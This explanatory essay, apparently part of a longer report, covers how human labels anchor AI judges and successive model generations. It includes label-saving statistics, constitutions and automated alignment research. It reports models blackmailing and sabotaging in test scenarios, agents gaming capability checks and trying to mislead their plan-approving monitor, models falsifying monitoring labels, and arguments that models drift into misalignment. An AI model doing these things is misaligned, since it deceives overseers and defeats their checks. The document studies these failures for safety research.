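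The saving in human labels depends on the correlation r between human and AI labels. If AI labels are plentiful, almost all the uncertainty comes from the differences between human and AI labels in the checked sample. The developer can reduce it by multiplying every AI label by a weight λ. The variance of a single difference is then

Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, AI) + λ² Var(AI).

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, AI)/Var(AI), which leaves a variance of (1 − r²) × Var(human). A given precision therefore requires only

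n = n₀(1 − r²)

human labels, where n₀ is the number required without a judge. With the best weight, a useless judge saves nothing but does no harm either.

For yes/no labels that are evenly balanced, with mistakes equally likely in both directions, the correlation is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement.

| Human–AI disagreement | Correlation r | Human labels saved | Human labels that replace 1,000 |
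|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 16% | 840 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 36% | 640 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 64% | 360 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 81% | 190 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 96% | 40 |

The share saved is the same number as the contraction factor of a relay link that flips verdicts at this rate.

Adding AI labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed below this floor. In an example from Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), r² is 0.7 and the developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings. The developer needs 65 human ratings with 2,000 AI ratings, and 60 with unlimited AI ratings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4, at which the human sample gives the precision of one about 1.5 times as large. For balanced labels, this means the AI and human labels can disagree on at most about 18% of cases.

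The savings are much smaller for rare events. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge catches half of them and wrongly flags an equal number of harmless ones. It disagrees with people on only 5% of answers, but r² is 0.22, so it saves 22% of the human labels instead of 81%. A judge that calls every answer harmless would also disagree with people on 5% of answers, but it would save no labels.

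A judge may also be reliable on some questions and poor on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developer can check more answers of the kinds the judge handles badly. One of Kim's examples has 500 answers of a kind where r² is 0.8 and 500 of a kind where it is 0.3. The best design uses 33 human reviews for the first kind and 61 for the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, spreading the reviews evenly would take about 101.

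Targeting therefore saves far less here than in RLTHF. But humans still review some confident errors, and the estimate stays unbiased because every answer has a known chance of selection and the formula corrects for the unequal chances.

### A judge no better than the model it evaluates

In a chain of AI supervision, the judge may have to assess a model more capable than itself. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are. The theorem covers yes/no scores, such as whether an answer is right or safe, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

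An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and never both get the same question wrong. The judge marks an answer right when it matches its own. The model is right on all of the 80% of questions where they agree, and on half of the 20% where they disagree. The judge's marks therefore narrow the model's errors down to a fifth of the questions but don't identify which of those answers are wrong. This gives an r² of 0.44, so people still have to supply 56% of the original number of labels. That share approaches 50% as both become more accurate, and it is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake.

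The limit is especially strict in safety tests, where the model's score is the share of its answers that are safe. If 99% of the answers are safe, a judge has to be right about more than 99% of them to cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

In practice, AI feedback usually reduced the number of human labels needed by less than the limit. On a knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found reductions of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In a weak-to-strong chain, weaker models judge stronger ones.

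The theorem concerns measuring a model, so it doesn't rule out a weak teacher training a better student. But a developer who wants to confirm that the student has improved needs at least half as many human labels as they would without an AI judge.

### Correcting the training itself

A corrected average shows how large a judge's bias is, but it doesn't stop training from rewarding that bias. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to the training objective in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. For each pair of answers with both a human and an AI label, they calculate the model's training error under each label. The average difference between the two errors estimates how far the AI labels distort the objective, and they subtract it from the error on the full AI-labelled dataset.

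If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them. If the new model gives a certain kind of answer twice as often as the old one, a human-labelled pair with two such answers counts four times as much. Reweighting works only if the old data contain some examples of each kind of answer, because a kind that people never saw has no examples to reweight.

Their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one is, apart from constants and settings of the training method,

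√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights).

N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, ν the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and v a measure of how flexible the model is. The first term shrinks as AI labels accumulate, but the other two don't. To keep the second term fixed, n has to grow in proportion to both v and ν. A judge that disagrees with people twice as often requires twice as many human labels. A more flexible model also requires more, because it can fit more complicated distortions.

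In the tests, Xia and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true labels for 20% of the examples. When the task was writing positive film reviews, a model trained in the usual way on this mixture beat the starting model 84% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 93%, close to the 96% reached when every label was correct.

These results are weaker evidence about biased judges than the title suggests, because random reversals are noise, and a consistent preference for flattery would be harder for a model to overcome. In the film-review task, the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini. The baselines for this method were the uncorrected mixture and the fully correct dataset, so the tests don't show how well a model would have done with the correct 20% alone. By the formula for averages, a judge that is wrong 40% of the time reduces the number of human labels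 needed by only 4%, which suggests that the model learned mostly from the correct labels.

### Fresh labels in every round

Human labels go out of date as training changes the model. A reward model learns from people's judgements of the model's current answers, but training the model against it then produces answers unlike any that people saw. Past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem known as overoptimisation. Iterated RLHF tries to prevent this by repeatedly collecting new labels on the latest answers and retraining the reward model.

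Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new reward model on labels for those pairs. They compared discarding earlier labels, mixing them with new ones in a training set of fixed size, and keeping them all.

Fresh labels helped regardless of how the old ones were used. Heavy training pushed the model's true score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Keeping every label worked best, while the fixed-size mixture of old and new labels did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Much of the benefit of pooling therefore probably came from having more labels, since the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round. The developer had already paid for the old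 labels, so keeping them added no labeling cost.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original instruction-tuned model and train it with the improved reward model. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had learned to exploit an early reward model often failed to recover, even with new labels. Better feedback may therefore come too late for a chain that trains each generation on top of the last, unless the developer can return to an earlier model.

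The "human" labels in these rounds came from a reward model with 7 billion parameters, roughly 40 to 100 times the size of the reward models that learned from it. Using a fixed stand-in let Wolf and colleagues measure the true score exactly, but its labels were more consistent than real people's and its standard never changed. Every round used the same small starting model and the same set of instructions, so the plateau shows that later labels were less useful for training that model. A more capable successor would produce new kinds of answers, and labels on those could be as useful as the first ones.

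### Why no percentage carries over

The number of human labels needed can vary by a factor of 25 depending only on the precision required. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of a new model's answers that people would approve, and the true share is close to half. The table gives the number of human labels needed for each margin of error at 95% confidence, using the formula for balanced labels and assuming unlimited AI labels.

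| Margin of error | No AI judge | 20% disagreement | 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | 246 | 73 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 456 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 1,825 |

With a judge, the requirement ranges from 73 to 6,147 human labels. That is roughly 0.07% to 6% of a set of 100,000 AI-labelled answers, or 0.0007% to 0.06% of a set of 10 million. Once the set is large, adding more AI labels hardly changes the number of human labels needed, so a developer who generates 100 times as much synthetic data can report a percentage 100 times smaller without reducing the human work.

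Measuring approval precisely in each group takes many more labels than measuring it across the whole population. At 20% disagreement, measuring approval to within 5 points takes 246 labels for the whole population, but doing so for each of 50 communities takes about 12,300 in total. A developer who collects only 246 labels will have about five from each community, too few to detect whether the judge is misreading any one community.

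The calculation also assumes that the human-checked answers resemble the new model's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual correction can fail when they don't. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Half of the human-checked answers are good, but the judge approves 60% of them, so the developer subtracts 10 points from the judge's later approval rates. Of the new model's answers, 80% are good and the judge approves 78%. Subtracting 10 points gives an estimate of 68%, which is 12 points too low.

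Lee and colleagues use a different formula, which estimates the judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately. If the judge approves a share p of the new answers, the corrected share is

(p − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3),

which gives the right answer, 80%, when p is 78%. In one of their examples with the same error rates, about 200 human labels are enough to narrow the 95% range to less than 10 points from end to end.

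This formula works if nothing but the mix of good and bad answers has changed. It fails if the new model's bad answers are more convincing, as they were when Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts. Suppose the judge now approves half of the bad answers and 82% of all answers. The formula then estimates that 87% of the answers are good, when the true share is 80%. Only human labels on the new model's answers can reveal the change in the judge's error rate.

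A developer can use a small pilot to decide how many labels to collect. People label a random sample of the new model's answers, the developer estimates how often the judge agrees with them, and the formula gives the size of the full sample. If the pilot overestimates agreement, the developer will collect too few labels, so a cautious developer would plan for somewhat less agreement than the pilot measured. In a chain, every generation needs its own pilot. If a judge disagreed with people on 5% of the last model's answers but disagrees on 20% of the new one's, the number of labels needed for a margin of 2 points rises from 456 to 1,537.

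## Written principles and human review in AI-run training

Developers can also keep human judgment in a chain by writing principles for every model to follow and by reviewing the work of AI agents that design and run the training. Both methods matter more as AI does more of the research.

### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains that AI leads a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but it was fully autonomous on none of it.

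Claude also rated how automated Anthropic's work was. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages, Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind of task. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the company from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

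The 26% is a share of tasks, so we can infer little from it about who supplies the values. An agent might write all the code for a training run whose goals come from a document that people wrote. In another run, people might write all the code but let an AI judge decide which answers to reward. AI supplies more of the values in the second run, even though the first is more automated.

"Human supervision" can also mean many things. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks and send people the 50 or so most urgent, about 1 in 2,000 of those flagged. Staff presumably also look at the results of work they delegate, but they can't be reading most of what the agents do.

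### A constitution as retained human data

A written constitution gives every generation of models the same human input with almost no extra effort. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model applying written principles replaced people in labelling answers for harmlessness. People still labelled answers for helpfulness.

The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is far more detailed. It sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude and, by its own account, directly shapes how Claude behaves. Its listed authors include "several Claude models", so it isn't purely human data. When a model drafts a sentence, people add judgment by choosing it over several alternatives, but they add very little if they accept it without much thought.

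A model that reads the constitution can recover something its predecessor lost, just as the translator can by also consulting the Russian original. But it can recover only what the constitution contains.

### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public evidence on how well this works. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from responding to fictional scenarios by blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

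They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, which only reduced the rate to 15%. They then had the model write new examples under instructions that encouraged it to reason about its ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The new examples showed the same refusals but with better reasons, and the rate fell to 3%. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

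A quite different dataset did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In its examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude wrote the advice, then reread it beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved in 22% of trials, wrote the training data. Given the text, it could write data that reflected better values than its own behaviour did. A retained text can therefore improve a later model as well as slow its decline. People still steered the process by comparing many versions of the data on tests they had designed. They also chose Sonnet 4 to write the data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to this misbehaviour.

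Older feedback was less useful. When the team used its existing reward model to select examples, the results were worse than the 15% from the first attempt. Kutasov and colleagues think that model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas these scenarios involved an agent acting by itself. General principles may carry over to new situations better than labels from old ones, although one comparison is weak evidence.

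The team also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit of constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own, so a model can know the constitution well without fully adopting it. The answers differed even in Claude Opus 4.5.

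Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment is broader than any one experiment supports, but Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem. After training on imitations of the test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that generalised better on their tests, but acknowledge that those tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

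Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe new failures in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Falsified labels would be especially damaging in a chain where each model labels data for the next.

### The same words, read differently

Even when a developer copies a constitution exactly, later models can interpret it differently. Suppose it includes a principle of respecting people's right to make their own choices. An early model and a later one can both quote the principle word for word, but when a smoker asks how to get fitter, the early model mentions smoking once and leaves the decision to the user, while the later model never mentions it.

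A small calculation, offered as an illustration and not a published result, gives a sense of how such shifts build up. Let dₜ be the distance between generation t's reading and the intended one. Each new model takes a share w of its reading from examples its predecessor wrote and the rest directly from the text, then adds its own shift b in the same direction:

dₜ₊₁ = w dₜ + b.

If w, the share of the reading that comes from the predecessor, is below 1, the distance settles at b/(1 − w). That is 2b when w is one-half and 10b when w is nine-tenths. If w is 1, the distance grows by b in every generation without limit. Rereading the text therefore limits the drift but doesn't eliminate it, because the reader's own bias enters each time.

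Human verdicts on particular cases would help settle how the constitution should be read, much as court decisions settle the meaning of a law. A developer could have people apply the constitution to a few hundred cases, keep their verdicts out of training, and test each generation of the model against them. This would be a new use for the anchors that detect drift in AI judges.

### AI agents that reduce alignment failures

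In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one kind of alignment failure in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

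The table shows what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the best method closed. Any method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks scored zero.

| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
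| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims the source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
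| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of many noisy attempts, usually more than 150. But the top-scoring methods also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat proposals from 28 safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers addressed. The researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference, whereas human research directions had helped in Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong project.

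People had already made most of the decisions about values. They chose the ten failures, selected the benchmarks and inspected samples from each by hand, wrote the scoring rule, and decided which capability losses to tolerate. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise, so the variety of tests mattered too. The training data needed little new human input, and about three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs. Human judgment entered mainly through the scores, as it did in the weak-to-strong project.

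The agents also exploited people's imprecise measurements. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The test closest to a real chain had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic notes that the researchers didn't test whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

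The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents involved resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 served as researcher, monitor and final investigator of cheating, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three roles.

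### What human reviewers miss

Chen and colleagues describe their task as comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark shows whether a method works. Much alignment research has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge what the evidence means. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people will often judge wrongly and not notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Their paper makes this case by argument and does not report an experiment.

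Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If further training then eliminates the obvious errors, reviewers find only 2 and miss 18. A developer who counts only the errors found would greatly overestimate the improvement, because that number falls by 97% while the number missed falls by less than a third.

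AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Agents produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow.

Combining studies can mislead even when none of them contains an error. If ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If they also share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten miss the flaw when it is false, the chance rises to about 1 in 10. Copies of one model are likely to share such assumptions, and human reviewers also share some assumptions with each other.

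In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on that process, because a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. They also expect agents to start designing the benchmarks, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that optimises for it. The August results aren't evidence against this argument, since people chose and checked those benchmarks.

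### When AI weakens the reviewer

The calculations for the noisy relay assumed that human readings stay equally accurate across generations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that using AI makes people worse at overseeing it. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who do a task less often also gradually lose the skill needed to check it.

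The evidence varies in strength, from decades of research on automation in other fields to recent user accounts and early studies. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise a sequence of actions they may not be able to follow.

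The greatest concern in the literature review about a chain of models is a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, the developer treats the approval as a sign of quality, and the next agent learns to write plans that are easier to approve. The literature review presents this loop as a possibility, and none of the experiments it covers follow the loop through successive generations.

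An approval that repeats the AI's recommendation adds no outside information, so it can't re-anchor anything. In the relay where each link gets 1% of judgments wrong, people with a correlation of 0.95 had to re-read about 26% of the judgments per generation to hold the model's error at 5%. If they examine only half of those and approve the rest automatically, the error settles at 8%. If they examine a tenth, it reaches 23%. The developer's records would show the same amount of human review in all three cases.

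Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers measure this problem by planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, which resembles the step that made Zhou's AI judge much harder to fool. Regular practice without AI would help reviewers keep their skills. These measures take time, and the monitoring could turn into workplace surveillance.

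### Whether successors will drift

The more hopeful view is that better-aligned models will help people judge and will pass on human values well enough. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is its best-known advocate. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports his view that frontier models are becoming more aligned with each iteration. He doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people. The nearer goal is a model that matches researchers at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

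Such a model could point out errors that reviewers overlook. In the earlier example, reviewers missed 18 subtle errors. An assistant that identified half of them would reduce the number missed to 9, provided that reviewers could recognise the errors it pointed out. The essay *Returning to ARC* warns that people will probably lose this ability at some level of AI capability, and that nobody knows which level.

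Leike also concedes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger likewise thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025). Their optimism about current models also rests on a chain with a lot of human correction. After Claude 4 showed serious failures, people investigated the causes and redesigned the training. The improvement since then is evidence that this kind of re-anchoring works, but it doesn't show what would happen without it.

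Transformer itself is more pessimistic and expects models to pass on blind spots that compound from one generation to the next. The article compares this to a game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" becomes "make your work look carefully checked". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk for AI that develops its own successors. Rare misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood", according to a passage quoted by The Decoder.

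In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal hypothesize that an aligned system will eventually become misaligned if developers keep modifying it, even if they select for alignment using fixed, imperfect tests. Aligned systems are a small subset of all possible systems, so random changes should tend to lead away from them. But misaligned systems that can pass every test are a small subset too. The argument works only if they greatly outnumber aligned ones, which nobody has established.

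In a simulation of 10,000 agents, some drift faster than others and selection gradually removes the fast ones. The aligned share then falls with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100. But if few of the initial agents drift slowly, undetectable misalignment builds up before the rate of drift levels off. A second simulation trains a model against a detector. The detector gradually becomes less reliable and misalignment grows, unless fooling the detector also makes the model less capable.

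Evidence from real models provides little support for the hypothesis so far. Clymer and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning seems mostly benign. In their small experiment, one model hardly drifted, while another became more misaligned and then less so.

A commenter on the post suggests that when further training damages a model's alignment, the model will usually revert towards its base model rather than towards a random goal. The chain of Bayesian learners similarly ended at their shared prior. The suggestion also fits Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining where its safety training had gaps. Some of those expectations probably came from science fiction about dangerous AIs, so reverting to them isn't necessarily safe.

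Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or harmless in practice, because drift may be slow enough for developers to keep finding better tests. Their argument relies on outside information, which could run out if the agents under test also design the new tests and people approve those tests without understanding them.
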